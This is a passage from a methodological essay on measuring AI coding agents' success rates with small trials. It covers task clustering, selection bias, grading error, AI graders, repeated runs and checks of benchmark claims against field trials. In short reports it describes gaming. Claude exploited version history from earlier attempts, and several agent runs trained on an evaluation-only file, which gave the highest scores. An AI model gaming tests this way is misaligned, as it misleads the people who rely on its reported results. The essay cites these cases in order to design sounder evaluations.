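Trouble with nbdev caused Devin to fail three tasks: connecting a time-tracking app to Apple's shortcuts, migrating a project to nbdev, and adding a styling package to another app. After one of these failures, the other two were unsurprising, so they added little information about Devin's success rate. Counting the three as one failure gives 3 successes in 18, or 17%, with a Wilson interval of 6% to 39%.

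That correction is rough and easy to abuse. Someone who looks for shared causes only among the failures will merge only failures, which raises the success rate. It's better to group tasks by something known before the trial, such as the repository they come from. The right correction also depends on whose work the trial is meant to represent. Husain complained that Devin struggled with internal tools that were critical at Answer.AI, so an estimate for Answer.AI's own work should include nbdev tasks as often as they come up there. An estimate for a company that doesn't use nbdev should leave out all three, which gives 3 successes in 17 tasks.

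Merging related tasks treats them as if they always succeed or fail together, but the link is usually weaker. Statisticians measure it with the intra-cluster correlation, r, which Littenberg and MacLean (2006) define in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. When r is 0, tasks from the same repository are no more alike than tasks from different ones, and when r is 1, all tasks from the same repository have the same result. If an agent succeeds half the time overall and r is 0.3, its chance of success on a task is 65% after one success in the same repository and 35% after one failure.

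The effect on precision follows from adding up variances. Suppose a trial has n tasks in groups of m, and each result has variance v. The variance of a group's total is the sum of its m variances plus a covariance of rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tasks:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv(1 + (m − 1)r)

There are n/m independent groups, so the variance of the grand total is nv(1 + (m − 1)r). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, (v/n)(1 + (m − 1)r). An average of N independent tasks would have variance v/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

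N = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a trial uses four tasks from each of five repositories, and outcomes within a repository have a correlation of 0.3, the twenty tasks provide as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 20/1.9, or about 10.5, independent tasks. If ten of the twenty succeed, accounting for this correlation widens the Wilson interval from 30–70% to about 24–76%.

| How the 20 tasks are spread | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
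|---|---|---|---|
| 20 repositories, 1 task each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 repositories, 2 tasks each | 18.2 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| 5 repositories, 4 tasks each | 15.4 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| 2 repositories, 10 tasks each | 10.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

More tasks from the same repositories soon add little information. With r at 0.3, a hundred tasks from five repositories count as about 15 independent ones, and no number of tasks from those five can count as more than 5/0.3, or about 17. A team with time for more tasks would learn more by drawing them from new repositories.

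All this assumes that the five repositories represent others. If the team wants a success rate for these five alone, the repositories are strata. Drawing tasks at random from each one then makes the estimate more precise, and the formula does not apply.

Nobody knows r in advance. Littenberg and MacLean calculated it for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 medical practices and got values from 0 to 0.29, with a median of about 0.02. The highest was for whether patients had had a kidney test on time, which depends largely on how the practice is run. For language models, Miller calculated standard errors with and without an allowance for related questions. On a set of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the allowance made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring that and solving 1 + 9r = 3.53 gives an r of about 0.28. The same calculation gives roughly 0.1 and 0.5 for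 two sets of reading questions that share passages. Based on these results, 0.3 is a reasonable guess for tasks with a lot in common, although none of them come from agent tasks.

Twenty results are too few to estimate r from the trial itself. Miller's method estimates the correlation from the data and suits large benchmarks, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals fall short of their stated coverage when there are few questions. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that includes the groups had the right coverage at every size. A simpler approach is to take at most one or two tasks from each repository or, if that isn't possible, to report the interval for both a low and a high value of r.

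Tasks can also be related through the test set-up. Anthropic points out that when several runs fail because of the same limit in the environment, such as too little memory, they are not independent, and the results no longer measure the agent reliably.

### Why more tasks do not cure a biased choice

Suppose an agent would complete half of the tasks in a large pool, but 65% of the tasks that people choose for it. If it completes 13 of 20 chosen tasks, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 82%, which includes the true 50%. If it completes 260 of 400, the interval runs from 60% to 70% and excludes the true rate. The larger trial is just as biased, but its narrower interval makes the wrong answer look more certain. No matter how many tasks a trial with this bias includes, its typical error will be at least as large as that of a trial with about eleven tasks drawn at random.

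The same thing happened on a much larger scale in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts. By May 2021, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, whom the polling firm Ipsos had recruited from a list of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points. The Facebook survey's estimate for April was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

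Bradley and colleagues split the error into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. A random draw keeps ρ close to zero. Suppose the agent could do half the tickets in a pool of 200, and a team picks twenty for the trial. Then σ is 0.5 and the middle factor is 3. If the correlation between being chosen and being doable is only 0.1, the error is 0.1 × 3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points. The agent would succeed on 13 of the twenty tickets, compared with an average of ten in a random draw. A team could easily introduce a correlation this small without noticing.

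*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, agrees that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size does not guarantee accuracy. But it argues that a survey that measures a level poorly can still be useful for other purposes, such as tracking trends. Similarly, a team that runs the same hand-picked tasks on each new version of an agent can learn whether it is improving on them, even if its success rate on those tasks differs from the rate across all its work. However, the bias may change between versions. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccinations as well as the level.

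### Choosing tasks to find failures

A random draw of tasks is inefficient for some purposes. If an agent succeeds on 90% of a team's work, twenty random tasks will produce about two failures, too few to learn much from. Rondon and colleagues rejected a random draw for a similar reason, arguing that it is useful for comparing populations but gives little guidance on improving an agent.

Anthropic recommends that developers start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures from their bug tracker and support queue, giving priority to those that affect users most. A small set is enough at that stage because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Anthropic also advises including cases where the agent should not do something. If developers only test whether the agent searches the web when it should, they may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

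Asgari and colleagues measured how many more failures a trial finds when its tasks are chosen for difficulty rather than at random. A typical agent failed 53 of the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the language model judged hardest, compared with 27 of a random 100. In a smaller set of 50 tasks, agents typically failed all ten of the tasks judged hardest, compared with about seven of a random ten. The hardest 100 tasks also cost more to run, about $80 compared with $45 for a random 100.

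Ranking several agents calls for a different choice of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests a rule that keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of agents pass, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish them. When Asgari and colleagues adapted the rule to estimate one agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was off by 12.6 points.

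A team that wants both a success rate and a collection of failures can draw one list of tasks at random, hand-pick a second list of tasks that look likely to fail, and count the results separately. It can also use a single list if it sorts the pool by expected difficulty, draws extra tasks at random from the hard group, and reweights the results. Reweighting works because each task's chance of selection is known, which isn't true of hand-picked tasks.

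## Running and grading the attempts

Besides the tasks drawn, a trial's result also depends on how the team runs the agent and who decides what worked. Husain and colleagues did not state a time limit or a rule for how much help Devin could get, so another team could not repeat their trial even with the same twenty tasks.

### What to settle before the first run

The team should record the agent's version, the model behind it and any settings, such as how long the model may reason. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of six coding agents and the names of their models. But they point out that a provider can change what runs behind a model's name at any time, so the team should also record the dates and finish the runs within a few days if it can.

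The prompt should be what a user would send, which is usually the ticket as written. If someone rewrites the ticket after a failure, the next run is a second attempt with a better prompt, and its result shouldn't replace the first.

Without a limit on time or cost, nobody can say when a stuck agent has failed. In a field trial, a run that reaches the limit should count as a failure, because a user would get nothing usable from it. Some benchmarks treat these runs differently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 software changes that engineers had written for the benchmark, with five runs per change and at most 1,000 steps per run. They discarded and repeated any run that hit a limit, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. If those 27 runs had been scored as zero, Opus 5.5 would have lost about three points, assuming the tasks were of average difficulty.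 That is most of its 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

The rule about human help matters just as much. Under a reasonable rule, the user may answer the agent's questions and supply passwords but not suggest a solution, and must record the minutes spent helping. A team may instead allow two rounds of review comments if its developers would give them anyway, but the trial then estimates the success rate with that review.

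Each attempt also needs a clean start. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Using closed tickets as tasks carries a similar risk, because the project's later history contains the fix. Vrdoljak and colleagues hide that history from the agent.

### What counts as success

Answer.AI's twenty results support quite different conclusions under different definitions of success:

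| Definition | Successes | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive tasks are failures | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3% to 38% |
| Inconclusive tasks are successes | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12% to 54% |
| Inconclusive tasks are left out | 3 of 17 (18%) | 4% to 43% |
| Inconclusive tasks are failures, and code must be correct | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1% to 32% |

A team that needed an agent to finish 40% of such tasks could reject Devin under the first and last definitions but not under the other two.

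The last row drops the plan for a Discord bot, which counted as a success despite its faulty code. But when Devin tried to connect a time-tracking app to Apple's shortcuts, the task counted as a failure, even though Devin gave the user useful notes and new ideas along with code that didn't work. Perhaps the user needed working code there. Without a written standard for each task, readers can't tell whether the two verdicts are consistent.

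Leaving out inconclusive tasks usually favours the agent, since people rarely feel unsure about a task that went well. It is better to allow only success and failure as grades, and to set a task aside only when the trial itself broke down, for example because a server was offline. The team writes a check for each task before the first run. For Answer.AI's failing login key, the check could have been whether Devin named the cause, and for the impossible Railway deployment, whether Devin told the user that Railway doesn't allow it. Devin would have failed both checks. For the security review, the check needed a list of known weaknesses and a maximum number of false alarms.

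Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends preparing a reference solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible. Vrdoljak and colleagues also require that the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment both score zero. A team that draws closed tickets can do this with little extra work because it already has the developers' fix.

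Skipping such checks can produce a misleading score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991. The model scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive scaffold.

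### Partial success and practice

*Testing Devin* (2024) describes a December 2024 trial in which an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application. Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest, a stand-in database client for unit tests. On another task it produced a decent draft, but the engineer thought of a better design midway and finished the work alone. The other eight failed even after rounds of conversation and correction. The trial cost $212 and produced one change that the engineer could merge as it was.

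One success in ten has an exact interval of 0.3% to 45%, so this result is compatible with Answer.AI's. Counting the draft as a success too gives an interval of 3% to 56%.

Four months later, the same engineer had kept the subscription and bought another for personal projects. The main lesson, according to *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), was to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work, not all of it. The engineer had learned to split large functions into pieces that Devin could test, and to start two or three copies of Devin on different designs and pursue the best. Cognition may also have improved Devin in those months, and one person's account isn't enough to separate the effect of any improvements from that of the engineer's learning.

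A trial with beginners measures how well the agent works for beginners. If the team wants to know how the agent would do after a few months of use, the users should first practise on tasks outside the sample. Keeping the results in the order users attempted the tasks also helps the team see whether they improve during the trial, although twenty tasks are enough to detect only a large improvement.

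The engineer's change of mind also raises the question of partial credit. An agent that does 40% of every task has a success rate of zero, but it may still be worth paying for. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, and Vrdoljak and colleagues give each task a list of weighted criteria. Under their scheme Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, but only 26.6% of its runs earned full credit. Both numbers are useful, but reading the 67.3% as a success rate would greatly overstate how often the agent fully completes a task.

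Partial credit can also reward work that nobody can use. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore cap the score when the work fails an essential criterion, and on some tasks they give zero for breaking a rule, such as a ban on changing the existing tests. Isaac Flath of Answer.AI described this problem with Devin, whose code seemed close to working but needed so many changes that starting from scratch would have been better. For a small trial, I would keep a strict success rate as the main result and also record how many minutes a person needed to finish each task.

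### Errors in grading

Graders make mistakes, and with a low success rate even a few mistakes distort the result. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good work and also passes 10% of bad work. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the share of attempts that pass is

p = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ) = 0.1 + 0.8θ

An observed 15% then means a true rate of (0.15 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 6%. In a trial of twenty tasks with three passes, roughly two of the three would be bad work wrongly graded as passing. At high success rates, grading errors make the observed rate too low, so an observed 85% would mean a true rate of about 94%.

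The general formula is

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of good work that the grader passes and f is the share of bad work that it passes. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders.

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. For three successes in twenty attempts, correcting both ends of the Wilson interval gives a range from 0% to 33%, with the negative lower end raised to zero. This range assumes that the team knows s and f exactly, but it usually has to estimate them from a few attempts whose true result it knows. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels of one kind for a set of films, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank a difference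 between two conditions from 11 points to 3, with an interval from −15 to +20.

The formula also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because s − f is then small and dividing by it magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for an AI grader, Mistral Large, on biology questions. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes about eleven points in the estimate. Because s − f differed so much between the two models, correcting one model's pass rate with the grader's error rates on the other could even reverse which model seemed better. A team that compares two agents therefore needs to check the grader on both.

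People who grade an agent's work may lean towards the result they expect. If the tasks are closed tickets, the team can mix the agent's patches with the developers' original fixes, remove the names and have someone grade them all without knowing which is which. This also shows how often the grader passes human work, which matters because maintainers reject some human work too.

A second person should grade the same attempts independently, at least where the verdict takes judgement. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent the graders are when most attempts fail. Suppose two graders each pass three of twenty attempts but agree on two of those passes. They agree on 18 of the 20 verdicts, or 90%, but two graders who each passed 15% of attempts at random would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61. The team should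 settle the disputed cases by discussion or a third opinion, and report how many there were.

### AI graders

AI models can grade hundreds of attempts cheaply, but their grades are biased. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of coding sessions. Each pair had one session run on each model. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the session run on its own model family, and in 5% each preferred the other. The bias was strongest on how pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective of the five criteria.

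Many researchers check an AI grader against a sample of human grades and, if agreement is high, treat its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows why this is risky, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six AI models graded the essays, and their average grades agreed well with human grades on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial"). The AI grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but grades from trained people on all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The AI models had overrated essays on one topic by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those on another. A bias this small has little effect on measures of agreement, but with hundreds of essays it is enough to produce a false finding.

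With pass/fail grades, higher agreement reduces the risk of false findings, but not to the intended 5%. In Arawjo's simulations, the rate could still be 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

The remedy is to have people grade a random subset and use their grades to correct the AI grader's results, a method called prediction-powered inference. The simplest form adds the average difference between the human and AI grades in the subset to the AI grader's overall average. Suppose an AI grader passes 60% of 200 attempts. People grade a random 30 of them and pass 15, while the AI grader passes 18 of the same 30. The difference is −10 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 50%. The confidence interval also has to allow for the uncertainty in that difference. On the essays, the corrected analysis found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31), and it gave a false alarm in 5% of 300 repetitions,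 each with a different random choice of essays for people to grade.

Arawjo recommends 30 or more human grades per agent or condition, and no fewer than 15. People must grade a random selection of attempts, and developers must adjust the AI grader's instructions using other examples. The human graders shouldn't see the AI's verdicts, which can sway them.

In a trial of twenty tasks, an AI grader saves almost nothing. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human grades that a mixed set is worth:

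L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

Here L is the number of human grades, N is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between human and AI grades. With 30 human grades, 200 attempts and a ρ² of 0.4, the mixed set is equivalent to about 45 human grades. With 15 human grades and 20 attempts, it is equivalent to fewer than 17, so the team would do better to grade the remaining five attempts by hand.

### More tasks or more runs

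An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied at temperature 0, a setting that in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and produced different solutions.

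It is tempting to deal with this by running each task several times, but new tasks usually improve the estimate more. The variance of a single result has two parts. Between-task variance, B, measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. Within-task variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks, where p is the chance of success on each one. It equals the probability that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds. For n tasks with m runs each,

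standard error = √(B/n + W/(nm))

Repeating tasks shrinks only the second term. With B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, the standard error is 0.11 for twenty tasks run once, 0.09 for twenty tasks run five times, and 0.05 for a hundred tasks run once. Running twenty tasks five times is as precise as running about 29 tasks once, and no number of repeats would make those twenty tasks more precise than about 33 tasks run once.

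Published results are enough to work out the split. Podivilov and colleagues ran an agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 task set-ups. It always passed 15, never passed one, and sometimes passed the other 16. Multiplying the variance between whole runs by 500 gives W for Bjarnason and colleagues' agents.

| Agent | B | W | 20 tasks, 1 run | 20 tasks, 5 runs | 100 tasks, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
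| Example above | 0.15 | 0.10 | 11.2 points | 9.2 points | 5.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 10.1 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0.11 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

These splits are rough, and GLM-5.1 is probably at the high end for W, because Podivilov and colleagues chose it for being unsteady. Even so, a hundred tasks run once gave a much smaller standard error in every case. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that the gain from repeats on programming problems was at most a factor of 1.05 to 1.71, depending on the system, compared with 1.67 in the example. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' results, intervals that allow for the choice of tasks were two to ten times as wide as those that allow only for variation between runs.

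In the example, treating the hundred runs of twenty tasks as a hundred independent results would give a standard error of 5 points when the true figure is 9. The team should first average the runs of each task, then calculate the interval from the twenty averages.

Repeats make more sense when a new task is expensive to prepare. If adding a task costs c times as much as one run, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses about √(cW/B) runs per task. In the example, that is two runs per task if preparing a task costs six times as much as running it once. Repeats are also the right choice when the twenty tasks are the whole job, such as a fixed set of monthly reports. There are no other tasks to generalise to, so B drops out of the standard error, and five runs per task cut it from 7 points to 3.

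### Consistency

Running each task several times can show whether an agent is reliable, which a single run can't. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in k tries, and pass^k, the share that it completes every time. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, DeepSWE-preview completed 34.4% of tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have had many tasks on which it either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

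Newer agents' results also vary between runs. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 of the 100 tasks, but all five times on only 9. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and all five times on 15. Opus 5.5 would therefore suit a user who can run several attempts and recognise a good one, and GPT-6 Astra would suit someone who has to rely on a single attempt. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. The amount of variation also differs between models. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of web development, the standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, although three runs per model give only a coarse estimate.

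A team should decide how many tries the agent gets before the trial starts. If the team reruns each failure once and counts any success, the success rate it reports is really pass@2. In the example with W = 0.10, this would raise a 50% success rate to 60%. Pass@2 is a fair measure if users will retry failed tasks and can tell when an attempt has failed.

Keeping the highest-scoring of several attempts can also mean keeping one that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents on two models, 52 times per combination, on the single task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Choosing the best of three rule-abiding attempts reliably gave a better program. But ten of the 312 attempts broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and these included the seven highest scores. Choosing by score alone would likely have selected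 a rule-breaking attempt, so the check for broken rules has to come first. Three attempts were also far too few to rank the agents. When they compared two agents on the same model by the average of three rule-abiding attempts each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

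## Checking a benchmark score against a field trial

When Cognition announced Devin in March 2024, it published a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects. Devin's success rate in Answer.AI's trial was 15%, about one percentage point higher, although the trial became known as evidence that Devin did not live up to its publicity.

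The trial contradicted Cognition's marketing, not its benchmark score. Husain and colleagues recall that Cognition presented Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer and showed a video of it completing a paid freelance job. But Devin's score of 13.86% meant that it failed about six in seven of the benchmark's tasks. The score drew attention because, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the best earlier system had reached only 4.80%, even when given a list of the files to edit.

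The match is poor evidence that the score was accurate. An agent with a true success rate of 13.86% would fail all twenty tasks about 5% of the time and complete six or more about 5% of the time. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level would therefore not have rejected the score even if Devin had failed every task, and would have rejected it only if Devin had completed at least seven.

The two figures also measure different things:

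| | SWE-bench score | Answer.AI's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 570 issues, drawn at random from 2,294 | 20 of the team's own, mostly new projects and research |
| Success | The project's unit tests pass | The user judges the result |
| Time limit | 45 minutes | None stated; some attempts took days |
| Help during the task | None | Conversation with the user |
| Version of Devin | March 2024 | Winter of 2024–25 |
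| Successes | 79 | 3 |

Cognition drew its 570 issues at random, so the score has a narrow Wilson interval, from 11% to 17%, but that interval applies only to SWE-bench issues. The closest tasks in Answer.AI's trial were the five changes to existing projects, and Devin failed all of them. If its true success rate on such tasks were 13.86%, the same as its benchmark score, it would fail all five 47% of the time, so these results don't contradict the score.

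### Why a score and a trial can differ

The choice of tasks alone can greatly change a result. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares several models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line terminal. Cognition's model, SWE-2, scored 92.8% on version 2.1 and 27.3% on version 4, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% and 55.8%. A team that saw only the version 2.1 scores would have thought the two models about equal.

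Benchmark scores also depend on how the agent is set up. The research group Epoch AI runs many models on SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that engineers checked. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the scaffold, the computing environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. Extra information also raises scores. Devin solved 23% of 100 sampled tasks when Cognition gave it the final tests along with the issue. A benchmark may also allow more attempts than a user would make, which raises the score.

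Leaked answers mainly affect public benchmarks. A model may have seen the fix during training, or the agent may find it online during the run. Cognition removed later versions of the code and inspected Devin's successful runs by hand, but it acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had been trained on data from the same projects. A team's private tickets are much less likely to have leaked.

The remaining difference is the grader, and METR has measured its effect directly. Before discussing those studies, we consider what twenty tasks can show when none of these differences affects the result. A field trial can only test whether a benchmark score is a good forecast of the agent's success rate on the team's own work. Showing that a developer miscounted the score would require running the benchmark again.

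### Twenty tasks against a score of 70%

Suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark, and a team wants to know whether it would also complete 70% of the team's own tasks. The team tests it on twenty of them, drawn at random. If it would, the chance of nine or fewer successes is 1.7%, and the chance of ten or fewer is 4.8%. The chance of nineteen or more is 0.8%, and the chance of eighteen or more is 3.5%.

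A two-sided test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each end. It therefore rejects the 70% score at 9 successes or fewer and at 19 or more. Any result from 10 to 18 is compatible with the score.

With a range this wide, the trial can miss a large shortfall. If the agent's true rate on the team's work is 35%, half the benchmark score, it will complete nine tasks or fewer 88% of the time, so the trial has 88% power. If the true rate is 50%, the power is only 41%, and raising the power to 80% would take about fifty tasks.

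The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Benchmark score | Compatible results in 20 tasks | Power if the true rate is half the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 5 | almost 0% |
| 30% | 2 to 10 | 18% |
| 50% | 6 to 14 | 62% |
| 70% | 10 to 18 | 88% |
| 90% | 15 to 20 | 99% |

A small field trial is a reasonable check on a high benchmark score but is nearly useless for checking a low one. An agent that completes 10% of tasks will fail every task in a twenty-task trial 12% of the time, so even a trial with no successes can't show that the agent's true rate is below 10%.

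The test treats the benchmark score as exact, although it is also an estimate. This hardly matters for a benchmark of 500 tasks, where a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The trial's margin is 20 points, and combining the two gives 20.5. If the score comes from only 50 tasks, the team should compare the two results with Fisher's exact test instead.

### What it takes to confirm a score

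If the agent completes thirteen of the twenty tasks, the team can report that its result is "not significantly different" from 70%. Thirteen successes are also not significantly different from 45% or 80%, so the result does not confirm the 70% score, though people often read the phrase that way. A smaller trial would make it even easier to report no significant difference. With only three tasks, every possible result, even three failures, would be compatible with a score of 70%.

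The phrase "not statistically significant" causes the same trouble when people compare models. Vrdoljak and colleagues use it to describe Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. Their 100 tasks cannot settle which model is better, and the two could still differ by several points.

To confirm a benchmark score, a team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, such as 10 points. It then assumes that the true rate lies outside the margin and looks for enough evidence to reject that assumption. For a score of 70%, it must reject both a true rate of 60% or less and a true rate of 80% or more. If each of these two tests has a 5% chance of error, the team can declare the rates equivalent when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 60% and 80%.

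The number of tasks follows from two requirements. Let SE be the standard error of the trial's success rate. A 90% interval extends 1.645 SE on either side of the observed rate, so the observed rate must be at least that far inside the margin. But the observed rate will also miss the true one by chance. If the true rate is exactly 70%, the observed rate falls within 1.28 SE of it 80% of the time. For 80% power, the margin must have room for both:

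1.645 SE + 1.28 SE = 0.10

This gives an SE of 0.034. Since SE = √(0.7 × 0.3/n),

n = 0.21 / 0.034² ≈ 180

The team would need about 180 tasks, nine times as many as it has. That assumes the favourable case, in which the agent's true rate on the team's work equals the benchmark score. A true rate of 65% would still be equivalent to the score, but showing this would take about 560 tasks because 65% is closer to the edge of the range the team counts as equivalent.

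With twenty tasks, the standard error for a 70% success rate is 10 points, so the smallest margin the team could test with 80% power is about 30 points. A test with that margin could only confirm that the true rate is between 40% and 100%, which would be of little use.

An exact match is still some evidence. Fourteen successes in twenty are about five times as likely at a true rate of 70% as at 50%, but only 1.5 times as likely at 70% as at 60%. The match therefore gives a team some reason to doubt that the true rate is 50%, but almost no reason to doubt that it is 60%.

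### From passing tests to mergeable code

Most coding benchmarks grade an attempt by running tests, but a developer who receives the code also cares whether it is documented, readable and consistent with the rest of the project. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 measured how much this matters on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed, and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average.

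METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold and graded its attempts with the tests the developers had written for their own fixes. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 issues, looking for faults that would prevent a maintainer from merging it. They judged all 15 unmergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

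All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, and three had poor documentation. In one, the main function was wrong even though the tests passed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole job. It calls these estimates very rough.

METR's first chart showed a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for the mergeable share, which is what the Wald formula gives when there are no successes. METR later replaced the chart and noted the error. The exact interval for 0 successes out of 15 is 0% to 22%.

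For the four attempts that passed the tests, the exact interval for the usable share is much wider, from 0% to 60%. The small study was therefore good evidence that passing the tests did not guarantee usable code, but it was too small to estimate precisely how much of the passing code was usable. For an agent with a score of 70%, the success rate could be anywhere from near zero to 42%.

METR (2026) followed up with a study large enough to estimate the gap. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 issues. METR mixed in 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

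METR used this figure to adjust the agents' results. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, METR divides that by 68% and reports 50%. This is the correction for grading errors, (p − f)/(s − f), with s = 0.68 and f = 0. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch.

After the adjustment, the agents' success rates were about half of what the benchmark's tests gave, and the average gap was 24 percentage points (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejections were about style, but in others the patch broke other code or did not fix the problem.

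In the second study, before any adjustment, maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. At those rates, four rejections in a row would happen between 6% and 20% of the time, so the first study's result now looks unremarkable. The first study correctly showed that passing the tests overstates how often maintainers accept a patch, but it was too small to show by how much.

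I trust the existence of a large gap much more than the 24-point estimate of its size. The baseline of 68% comes from 47 patches, so its Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%, and METR did not include that uncertainty. An agent whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time could have an adjusted rate from 43% to 63%. METR also calculated its intervals as if the patches were independent, although several often addressed the same issue and four people did all the judging. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so nobody can tell whether the project or the person was unusually strict.

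METR points out that the two studies are not strictly comparable. The first had much harder tasks, with human fixes that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the second. The first also counted missing tests as a fault, while maintainers in the second were told to ignore them. Counting missing tests doesn't explain the first study's zero, because every attempt had at least three kinds of fault and would still have had at least two without that one.

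METR's most important caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their patches. A human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and many of the rejected patches might have needed only one more round. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures describe agents of 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

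### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified and its successors

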